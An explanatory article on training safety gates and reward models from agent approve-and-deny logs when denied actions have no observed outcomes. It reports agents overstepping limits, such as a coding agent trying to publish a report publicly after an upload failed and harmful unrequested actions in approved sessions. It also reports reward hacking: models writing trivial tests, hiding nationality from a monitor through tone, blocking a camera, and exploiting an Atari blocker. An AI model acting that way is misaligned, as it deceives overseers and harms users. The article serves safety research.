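# Learning from human approve and deny logs when denied actions are never observed

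## What an approve-and-deny log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, which is why many agents ask a human reviewer for permission before acting. The software usually keeps an approve-and-deny log, which records each proposed action, the reviewer's decision and, if the action was approved, what it led to.

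A company can use the thousands of human judgements in an approve-and-deny log to build a gate, which is a model or rule that approves or denies actions in place of a reviewer or alongside one. It can also use them to train a reward model, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, or to adjust the agent directly. But the log contains outcomes only for the actions that reviewers approved. Because reviewers deny actions for reasons, the missing outcomes may be quite unlike the recorded ones. Lenders, courts and hospitals have had the same gap in their records for decades.

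### From prompt to log row

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows what a reviewer sees before approving or denying an action. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the prompt displays the command `npm test`, a one-line description and a question about whether to proceed. The reviewer can answer yes, answer yes and stop further prompts for similar commands, switch the session to automatic checking, or answer no. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software, the agent waits until the reviewer answers, and an application can also let the reviewer approve an altered action, such as one with a safer file path.

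Claude Code can export two events for each action, which an analyst can join by a shared identifier. The decision event records the tool, the verdict (accept or reject) and the source of the verdict. The result event records the running time, whether the tool succeeded and, if it failed, the type of error. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same split in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A rejected action has no result event because, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide, "Rejected calls don't produce a tool result". Better logging would not fill this gap, since the command never ran and had no effects to record.

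The export omits the text of the command unless an administrator turns it on. An "accept" may come from a person, a script, a company policy or a rule that the user saved weeks earlier by choosing not to see the prompt again. A "reject" may mean that the user closed the prompt without answering it. "Success" means only that the tool ran without an error, so a command that wipes the wrong directory can be logged as a success. Even for approved actions, the team has to learn about any harm from another source, such as an incident report or a colleague's complaint, and add it to the row.

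The log also leaves out most of the reviewer's reasons. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the environment the agent was running in, whether the action fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. A row that holds a tool name and a command captures little of this. A bare "reject" also doesn't show whether the user objects to one command or to the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make.

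### Notation and two conditions

Let X be the features that the log records about an action, such as the tool, the command and the project. A is the decision, with A = 1 for an approval and A = 0 for a denial, and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for harm and Y = 0 for no harm. Every proposed action has a Y, the outcome that would follow if it ran, but the log contains Y only where A = 1. Outcomes observed only for cases that an earlier decision let through are called *selective labels*.

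*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if that outcome was observed and 0 otherwise, and Y is the recorded outcome. For a denied case, Y is 0 whatever Y\* is, but 0 is also the code for "no harm". A data pipeline that fills blank outcomes with zeros therefore labels every denied action as safe.

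The *propensity*, e(X), is the probability that the reviewers approve an action with features X. With it, the harm rate among all proposed actions with those features splits into an approved part and a denied part:

P(Y = 1 | X) = e(X) · P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) + (1 − e(X)) · P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0)

An analyst can estimate e(X), the probability of approval, from the log because every row holds a decision. The approved rows also give P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1), the harm rate among approved actions, but nothing in the log gives P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), the rate among denied ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on approved rows therefore estimates a different quantity from the one its builders wanted. They wanted the probability that an action does harm, but the model estimates that probability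 only for actions a person has already judged acceptable.

Two conditions together would make the difference harmless. The first, *ignorable denial*, is that among actions with the same recorded features, approved and denied ones are equally likely to be harmful, so P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) equals P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1). Statisticians say that the outcomes are "missing at random", which is confusing because the reviewers don't have to decide at random. They can deny risky kinds of action as often as they like, provided the log records whatever made those actions risky. The condition fails when a reviewer denies an upload because the address belongs to a former contractor, but the log records only "network upload" and a file size. An approved upload of the same size to the company's own server has the same X and a much lower risk.

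*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of action has some chance of approval, so that e(X) is above zero everywhere. Proofs often require strict overlap, which keeps e(X) above some fixed positive number. Overlap fails when reviewers deny every deletion in a storage area that several teams share. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a similar example from New Hampshire law, under which defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so data on released defendants may contain no murder cases. Overlap can fail even if the log records everything the reviewers knew. A model will still produce an estimate for those deletions, but it will be extrapolating from other kinds of action.

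### A running example

Suppose a coding agent at a company proposes 10,000 actions. Most are routine, such as running tests. Some are network uploads, which send files to another machine, and a few are deletions in shared storage. For simplicity, suppose also that the company eventually notices every harm an approved action causes and records it in the log.

| Kind of action | Proposed | Approved | Harmful among approved | Harm rate among approved |
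|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 8,000 | 7,900 | 79 | 1% |
| Network uploads | 1,500 | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Deletions in shared storage | 500 | 0 | none observed | unknown |
| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 124 | 1.41% |

This is all the company can see. The propensity of approval is 98.75% for routine commands, 60% for uploads and zero for deletions. These reviewers deny 12% of proposals, which makes them stricter than real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

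Because the example is fictional, it can also include what would have happened if the reviewers had approved everything.

| Kind of action | Denied | Harmful if run | Harm rate among denied | Harm rate among all proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.11% |
| Network uploads | 600 | 180 | 30% | 15% |
| Deletions in shared storage | 500 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| All | 1,200 | 290 | 24.2% | 4.14% |

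Harm follows 1.41% of the approved actions but would follow 4.14% of all proposed ones. For uploads, the figures are 5% and 15%. (The equation above gives the same answer: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.) The gap exists because the reviewers in the example are fairly good at spotting harmful actions. The actions they denied were about 17 times as likely to do harm as the ones they approved, so the approved actions are a poor guide to the denied ones.

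Suppose the company tolerates a harm rate of up to 10% on uploads and trains a gate on the approved rows. The gate estimates the risk at 5%, so it approves all 1,500 uploads. The company expects 75 of them to be harmful, but 225 are, a rate of 15%, which is above its limit.

### Unrecorded knowledge and missing approvals

The 290 harmful actions among the denials are invisible for two reasons, which require different remedies.

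When judging uploads, the reviewers knew something that the log does not record. Overlap holds because many uploads were approved and many were denied, but ignorable denial fails badly. It also fails for routine commands, to a lesser extent. An analyst who assumed ignorable denial would apply the harm rate among approved actions of each type to the denied ones, and so expect one harmful action among the 100 denied commands and 30 among the 600 denied uploads. The true figures are 10 and 180, so the analyst would miss 159 harmful actions, nearly all of them uploads. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

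The reviewers denied all 500 deletions, so the analyst has no approved deletions from which to calculate even a misleading harm rate. Those 500 were the remaining 100 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones. Collecting more of the same data would not help. If the agent proposed ten times as many actions and the reviewers kept to their habits, the log would contain 5,000 deletions and no outcome for any of them.

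Recording more about each upload is usually worth doing and can make denial ignorable, but it can also remove overlap. Suppose the reviewers had approved all uploads to company servers and denied all others. Once the log records the destination, denial is ignorable, since no difference in risk remains between approved and denied uploads with the same features. But there is no longer any overlap, because nobody has ever approved an upload to an outside address, so the log has no outcomes for outside uploads, just as it has none for deletions. Richer features help only where the reviewers sometimes decided differently on actions that look the same in the log.

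### Wrong approvals come to light, wrong denials do not

Reviewers can err by approving a harmful action or by denying a harmless one. In the running example, they made 124 wrong approvals and 910 wrong denials, but the company knows only about the wrong approvals.

Wrong approvals leave evidence because the approved action has effects that people can notice and report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reviewing old sessions can also reveal wrong approvals. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions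 that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

Damage from a wrong approval can go unnoticed for months, so a real log will mark some harmful actions as harmless. But the log never contains evidence that a denial was wrong, because the denied action never ran. A blocked upload that would have been fine looks the same as one that would have leaked customer data. An expert or a model can judge the blocked action afterwards, but that judgment is another prediction of what would have happened.

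Researchers can directly count both wrong approvals and wrong denials only when the right answers are known in advance, as they can be in an experiment. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 91.7% of legitimate ones, so they denied about one legitimate request in twelve. A working log would not distinguish those mistaken denials from correct ones.

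*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) models this asymmetry mathematically. Accepting a case brings a gain if it turns out well and a loss if it does not. Rejecting it counts as zero, because the actual loss from a rejection depends on an outcome that nobody observes and is, in Wei's word, "unknowable". The decision-maker keeps a count of accepted cases and a count of successes among them. Only acceptances change these counts, so someone who wrongly concludes that a kind of case is not worth accepting can go on rejecting it forever without seeing any evidence to the contrary.

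A change in the approval rate over time is weak evidence that reviewers have learned about outcomes. Reviewers can see only the mistakes they make by approving, which might make them stricter, but prompts are tiresome, which strongly encourages them to approve more. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically.

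### What a denial does to the rest of the session

Unlike loan applications, which are more or less independent, an agent's actions come in sequences, and a denial changes what comes after it. In Claude Code, if the user denies an action with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the denial and carries on. If the user denies an action in the main conversation without a comment, the agent's turn ends. Whether the user adds a comment therefore determines whether the log contains any further actions from that attempt.

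When the agent continues after a denial, it often tries something else, which may not be safer. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. A technical failure blocked the original upload in this case, but a denial would block it in the same way.

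A denial can change who decides next. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and since August 2026 this mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The human decisions in such a session therefore come disproportionately from periods after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent.

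Some approved actions therefore appear in the log only because an earlier action was denied, and the missing outcome of a denied action includes everything the agent would have done after it. The running example ignores this and treats the 10,000 actions as independent. This simplification is reasonable for uploads that end a task but poor for a command that the next twenty steps depend on.

### The same gap in medicine, bail and lending

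Medical researchers met this problem first, in studies of diagnostic tests. They measure a cheap test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive test, such as a biopsy. But doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose cheap test suggests disease, so researchers don't know whether the other patients have it. The resulting error is called *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

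*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which a clinic screens 500 people with a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only people who had biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people in each group to the whole group. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one eighth), so the corrected sensitivity is 67 of 117, or 57%.

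The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy, which is the same assumption as ignorable denial. It also depends heavily on very few people. If one of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would rise from 77% to 87%. If none had, it would be 100%. Estimates from an approval log can be unstable in the same way when reviewers approved only a handful of some kind of action.

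*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Of these, 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

The name "selective labels" comes from machine learning. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*, whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the data for comparing a model with the judges depend on the judges' own decisions. The paper also proposes contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Lending has the same structure, since a bank sees repayment or default only on loans it made. Credit scorers use the term "reject inference" for estimating how declined applicants would have behaved. D'Amour (2025) states the common difficulty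 in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the data for judging a new decision system come from the system one hopes to improve.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. They measured the probability that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. Among the examined patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 at predicting who would have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. That outcome was not available for patients without cardiac testing, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. Among these patients, the scores fell below chance, to between 0.381 and 0.478.

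The stand-in is imperfect, but Schubert and colleagues' explanation also holds up in simulation. Doctors send a patient with an unremarkable ECG for the examination only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. So an unremarkable ECG can be associated with disease among examined patients, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat it as a warning sign.

Doctors test the patients they worry about, whereas reviewers approve the actions they don't worry about, so selection in an approval log runs in the opposite direction. The same reversal could still occur if reviewers approve uploads to unfamiliar addresses only when they know the address is harmless. The approved uploads will then have an excellent safety record, and a gate trained on them may classify unfamiliar addresses as safe.

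## Choosing whether to predict the reviewer's decision or the action's consequence

A gate can predict either whether a reviewer would approve an action or whether the action would do harm. Every row of the log holds a decision, so a model trained to predict decisions has no missing labels. It averages out the reviewers' random mistakes but copies their consistent ones. The company's real concern is harm, but the harm label is missing for every denied action.

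### The loss for each target

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For yes-or-no labels, this is usually the log loss, ℓ(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. The loss is close to zero when p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label.

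Let q(X) be the predicted probability of approval, p(X) the predicted probability of harm, and r(X) the score from a reward model. R is the value the company puts on an outcome, such as +1 for a harmless action and −10 for a harmful one. The function σ turns a score into a probability. The weight on decisions in a mixture is λ, which is between 0 and 1.

| Model | Decision as target | Consequence as target | Mixture |
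|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | ℓ(A, q(X)), summed over all rows | ℓ(Y, p(X)), summed over approved rows | λ · ℓ(1 − A, p(X)) over all rows, plus (1 − λ) · ℓ(Y, p(X)) over approved rows |
| Reward model | ℓ(A, σ(r(X))), summed over all rows | (R − r(X))², summed over approved rows | λ times the first sum, plus (1 − λ) times the second |
| Agent policy | −q(X), averaged over the actions the agent proposes | −R, averaged over the same actions | −λ · q(X) − (1 − λ) · R, averaged over the same actions |

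The consequence losses for the gate and the reward model omit the denied rows. The agent policy is harder to handle because its average covers every action the new agent would propose, including actions that reviewers denied and actions that never appeared in the log.

The decision loss uses every logged action, but a model trained on it can still be much less safe than the reviewers it imitates. In the running example, reviewers approved 60% of network uploads, using knowledge that the log does not record. A gate whose only input is "network upload" predicts a 60% chance of approval for each one. If it approves every action with a predicted chance above 50%, it lets through all 1,500 uploads and all 8,000 routine commands, and denies the 500 deletions. It agrees with the reviewers on 9,300 of the 10,000 actions (93%), but it lets through 314 harmful actions, while the reviewers let through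 124.

Mixing the two targets in one score causes a different problem. In the gate's mixture, 1 − A treats every denial as a label of harm. For actions with propensity e and a harm rate h among the approved ones, the score that minimises the mixed loss is

p = [λ(1 − e) + (1 − λ)eh] / [λ + (1 − λ)e]

With λ = 0.5, the score for uploads is 27%, which doesn't match the share that reviewers denied (40%), the harm rate among approved uploads (5%) or the true harm rate (15%). No deletions were approved, so e is zero and their score is 100% for any λ above zero. A team that wants to use both kinds of evidence is better off training two models and combining their predictions when the gate decides, because each prediction then has a clear meaning that someone can check.

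### Scoring a denial as harm or as zero

Many training pipelines require a value in every row, so someone has to choose what to put in the blank ones, and that choice matters most for deletions.

| Kind of action | Estimated harm rate, denials left out | Denials scored as harm | Denials scored as no harm | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Network uploads | 5% | 43% | 3% | 15% |
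| Deletions in shared storage | no estimate | 100% | 0% | 20% |

If the team scores denials as harm, the gate learns that a deletion in shared storage always does damage, although 400 of the 500 deletions were harmless. Denying them all may still be the right decision, because a 20% risk would exceed the company's 10% limit for uploads if that limit also applied to deletions. But with the false scores, a model that generalises from the word "delete" may start to block the agent from removing its own temporary files. An analyst estimating how much damage the reviewers prevented would also count 500 harmful deletions instead of 100.

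Scoring denials as harmless is worse because it makes deletions look like the safest kind of action in the log. A gate trained on these labels approves every deletion, causing 100 harmful results.

The same thing happens with rewards. With the values above, a deletion that runs is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average. If a team records zero reward for each denial, its agent learns that proposing a deletion carries no penalty. That is correct as long as the same reviewers check every action, because the deletion will not run. If the company loosens the review, deletions take effect and the agent has learned no reason to avoid them. If the team instead records a reward of −10 for each denial, the agent learns to avoid deletions even when the user has asked for one and it would be harmless.

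### Imitating a person who blocks actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in imitating human interventions. A person watched a learning agent play three Atari games for the first 4.5 hours of its training and blocked any action that was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", on the person's decisions with the same log loss as above. They set a cautious threshold, so that the Blocker was more likely to stop a safe action than to miss a dangerous one, and replaced the person with it for another 12 to 24 hours.

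In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent with oversight caused no catastrophes, while an agent without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and collect more points, so the agent could earn more reward through deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, after which the death rate fell twentyfold. A small number of reviewer errors can therefore matter a great deal when an agent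 is rewarded for getting past the gate.

These conditions favoured imitation. Two of the researchers did the blocking themselves, and they had chosen catastrophes that a person can see coming and avert at the last moment. A blocked action was therefore nearly always harmful, and the decision was a good substitute for the consequence. The decision is much less likely to be a good substitute when a busy user is reading shell commands.

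The study also estimates the human time required by multiplying the seconds per observation, the observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only one observation in about 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Logs from a competent coding agent have the same drawback, because they contain few dangerous proposals.

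In a follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the human time by first having the agent learn a model of its surroundings. In a small grid world where the agent had to stay out of the water, a blocker trained on 1,000 supervised steps caught every dangerous action in a held-out test set. An agent training with a blocker of this kind still entered the water 22 times, compared with 100 times without one. These failures probably occurred because the agent's later behaviour, unlike the test set, did not resemble the training data. A gate that scores perfectly on held-out rows of a log may fail in the same way.

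### Predicting what users would permit

Recent studies predict individual users' permission decisions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States whether an imagined assistant could share items of their personal data with various tools. For each item, participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". To predict a user's decisions, the researchers then gave a language model that user's earlier answers and predictions based on users who had made similar choices.

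On 7,563 decisions by 181 users, the system agreed with the user 85.1% of the time. When it answered only high-confidence requests, agreement rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

Users had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a system that approved every request would have scored 69.3%. Without a record of a user's earlier answers, the researchers' system scored 66.9%. Wu and colleagues also counted only "always" and "never" as true labels, so the 85.1% excludes the harder cases, where users gave less definite answers. "Always" and "never" made up less than half of participants' answers when the assistant asked for data it needed.

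More importantly, agreement with users does not show that the users chose well. The researchers made their own list of the data each task required, and 97% of participants shared something not on it at least once. When participants mistakenly thought the assistant needed an item, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would share just as much, and an imperfect one could be much worse, like the gate above that agrees with reviewers on 93% of actions but lets through two and a half times as much harm.

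Even the meaning of an approval is uncertain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes whether the assigned task authorises an action from whether the user wants the agent to take it without asking. A single "approve" combines the two. Booking the $35 airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want to confirm the payment. Reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget goes beyond the task, though some users won't mind.

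In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then decided on the actions that their "ask" rules referred to them.

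| Prompt for an action beyond the task | Approved by those deciding everything | Approved by those seeing referred actions | Approved by those with standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
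| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column includes only people who had chosen "ask" for that category, so the comparison does not prove that writing rules made people more permissive. But a company that pooled decisions from all three interfaces would train on labels whose meaning varied with the interface.

Preferences also changed within the same person. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Among the overreach prompts they then saw, 56 matched an example to which the same person had answered "never" before the day began. They approved 24 of these. A gate trained on the earlier answers would block those 24 actions, while one trained on the later approvals would let them run. Neither label records harm, and no action caused any because the study was a simulation. A company that wants to distinguish these questions has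 to record in separate fields whether the task called for the action, whether the user wanted to be asked and what happened.

### Using decisions where experts agree and outcomes elsewhere

Decisions and outcomes can be combined without averaging them. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 to use the decision as a label only where experts almost always make the choice that hides the outcome. First, fit a model q(X) of the decisions, using every row. Then find the denied cases for which q(X) is below a small threshold, such as 5%, and add them to the approved rows with the experts' decision as the label. In an approve-and-deny log, the new label Ỹ is

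- Y, if the action was approved;
- 1 (harm), if the action was denied and q(X) < 0.05;
- missing, for all other denials.

The idea is that outcomes are completely absent only where experts are sure of themselves, so their certainty can fill the gap.

But a confident prediction of denial may reflect just one person's habits, for example when the same reviewer handles every action in a project. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues check for this in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) by calculating how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. They treat a case as consistent only if no single expert or handful of experts largely determines the prediction. They call the combined labelling *label amalgamation*.

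The 2021 method from De-Arteaga and colleagues can replace outcomes with decisions for both approvals and denials, which would be a mistake in an approval log. Reviewers in the running example approved 98.75% of routine commands, so a 95% cut-off would count those approvals as consistent and overwrite the 79 recorded harms with "no harm". The method also has a one-sided version, which should be used for an approval log and applied only to denials.

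Experts' decisions can be useful even where outcomes exist, because the recorded outcome is often narrower than what the experts care about. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but many children at risk need some other kind of help. The 2021 study, which used 46,544 calls, found that a model trained only on removals gave low priority to many cases in which investigators later confirmed the report or offered services. A model trained only on the workers' decisions did better on those cases and worse on removals. The combined model did much better than the removals model on confirmed reports and services, and about as well on removals. The comparison covers only investigated calls, since the others have no outcomes. An agent's log may have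 the same weakness if it records harm only through incident reports, which can miss less obvious privacy breaches.

Label amalgamation helps on average if, in the consistent cases, the decisions match the experts' real goal at least as often as the recorded outcomes do. Nobody can check this condition from the log, so De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. They used emergency-room records and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. They had defined the true need themselves, so they could measure how well each model ranked patients. A model trained only on hospital admissions scored about 0.795 throughout, where 0.5 is chance.

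| What the simulated experts did | Score of the combined model |
|---|---|
| Judged most patients accurately, guessed on the rest | 0.858 |
| Half of them turned away all women | 0.816 |
| All of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority | 0.807 |
| All of them turned away all women | 0.602 |

The method worked when only some experts were biased, and when all were biased but applied the bias unevenly. It failed when every expert applied the bias without exception, because the method could not then distinguish it from expertise. The researchers suggest comparing how often the model selects each group with and without the experts' labels. The gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points in the failed case and by 10 to 21 points in the other biased cases. This check is useful, but only to someone who already suspects which groups to compare.

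In the running example, the method labels all 500 deletions as harmful, which is the same mistake as before. The reviewers may have denied them because touching a shared folder is dangerous or because the word "delete" looks alarming, and their decisions would be equally consistent in either case. Reviewers approved 60% of uploads, so the method leaves the denied ones unlabelled and the estimate stays at 5%.

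It is impossible to tell from the approved rows whether the added labels helped. In a partly artificial dataset from 2018, the benefit appeared only when the test data also used experts' decisions as the right answers. A model could also have scored better on that test by copying a mistake the experts shared.

### Training an agent on approval alone

Another argument for training an agent on approval rather than outcomes, even when outcomes are available, concerns *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later pass it.

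Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. The agent learns to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the present step and γ discounts later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sum with rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the action will be later. Because later rewards don't count towards earlier actions, the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that would raise its reward later. It can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

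Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which was scored against those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored high on them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the programs scored lower on the model's own tests but did better on the separate set.

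In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. After ordinary training, the model revealed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

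The third setting was a small grid in which the agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the decision and scoring the result. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to steer the copy. Reviewers in an approval log decide before the action runs, as MONA requires. If a company revises past approvals after an incident, it brings outcomes into the approval signal and loses some of this protection. Approve-or-deny decisions are also cruder than MONA's second term, since a reviewer may approve a harmless command that does nothing for the task.

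An agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward, almost by definition, and is unlikely to learn a good strategy that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that prints the expected test answers, and the agent still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer. The experiments were small, with two steps per task for the language models. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

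MONA deals with outcomes that an agent can manipulate, which is a different problem from missing outcomes. If reviewers wrongly deny all deletions in shared storage, an agent trained on their approval will learn not to propose such deletions.

### A rule for choosing the target

The right target depends on the kind of action and on what the company will do with the model. For a gate that is supposed to prevent harm:

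1. Where reviewers have approved a reasonable number of similar actions and someone checks the results, predict the consequence. Never replace a recorded outcome with a decision.
2. Where reviewers almost always deny, use the denial as a label only if someone can give a reason for it that does not come from the log, such as a written policy or a past incident. Mark the label as a decision so that nobody later counts it as an observed harm.
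3. Where reviewers almost always deny and nobody can give such a reason, leave the label blank and send the action to a person.

If the gate is only meant to save reviewers time, it can predict their decisions. The company should then report the gate's accuracy as agreement with reviewers, not as safety. If an agent in training can influence how its results are measured, approval given in advance is a better training target than the measured results, provided the overseer can judge each step.

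Under this rule, the company in the running example would train on consequences for routine commands and uploads. It could not yet trust the 5% estimate for uploads, because that estimate leaves out the denied ones. The 500 deletions would stay unlabelled until someone could explain why the reviewers denied them.

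## Checking how far the reviewers' decisions can be trusted

Whichever target a company chooses, it should find out how good its reviewers are before it trains anything. Two numbers describe this for each kind of action. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of harmful actions that reviewers deny. The *false-denial rate*, f, is the share of harmless actions they deny.

In the running example, reviewers denied 290 of the 414 harmful actions, so c is 70%. They also denied 910 of the 9,586 harmless ones, so f is 9.5%. If h is the harm rate among all proposed actions, then

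P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = hc / [hc + (1 − h)f]

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

If c equals f, reviewers deny harmful and harmless actions equally often. Their decisions are then no better than chance at separating the two, both rates equal h, and denial is ignorable. Suppose the reviewers had caught only 14% of harmful actions and denied 3% of harmless ones. The harm rate among approved actions would be 3.7%, close to the overall 4.1%. Careless review is dangerous, and a model that imitates it will be too, but the log records more of the harm because more harmful actions are approved and their outcomes observed.

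### The fields an audit needs

An analyst who lacks a field has to assume something in its place.

| Field | Assumption that the field lets an analyst check | Where Claude Code records it |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Ignorable denial: the log includes whatever made the reviewer suspicious | Command and description, if an administrator turns them on |
| Who decided | One propensity, e(X), describes all reviewers | User identifier |
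| Time taken | The reviewer read the prompt, so the decision depended on the action | Optional traces, which time the wait for a decision |
| Position in the session | The propensity is the same at the first prompt and the sixtieth | Timestamp and sequence number |
| Click, standing rule or bypass mode | A person judged this action and could have denied it, which overlap requires | Source of the decision, and a separate event for changes of mode |

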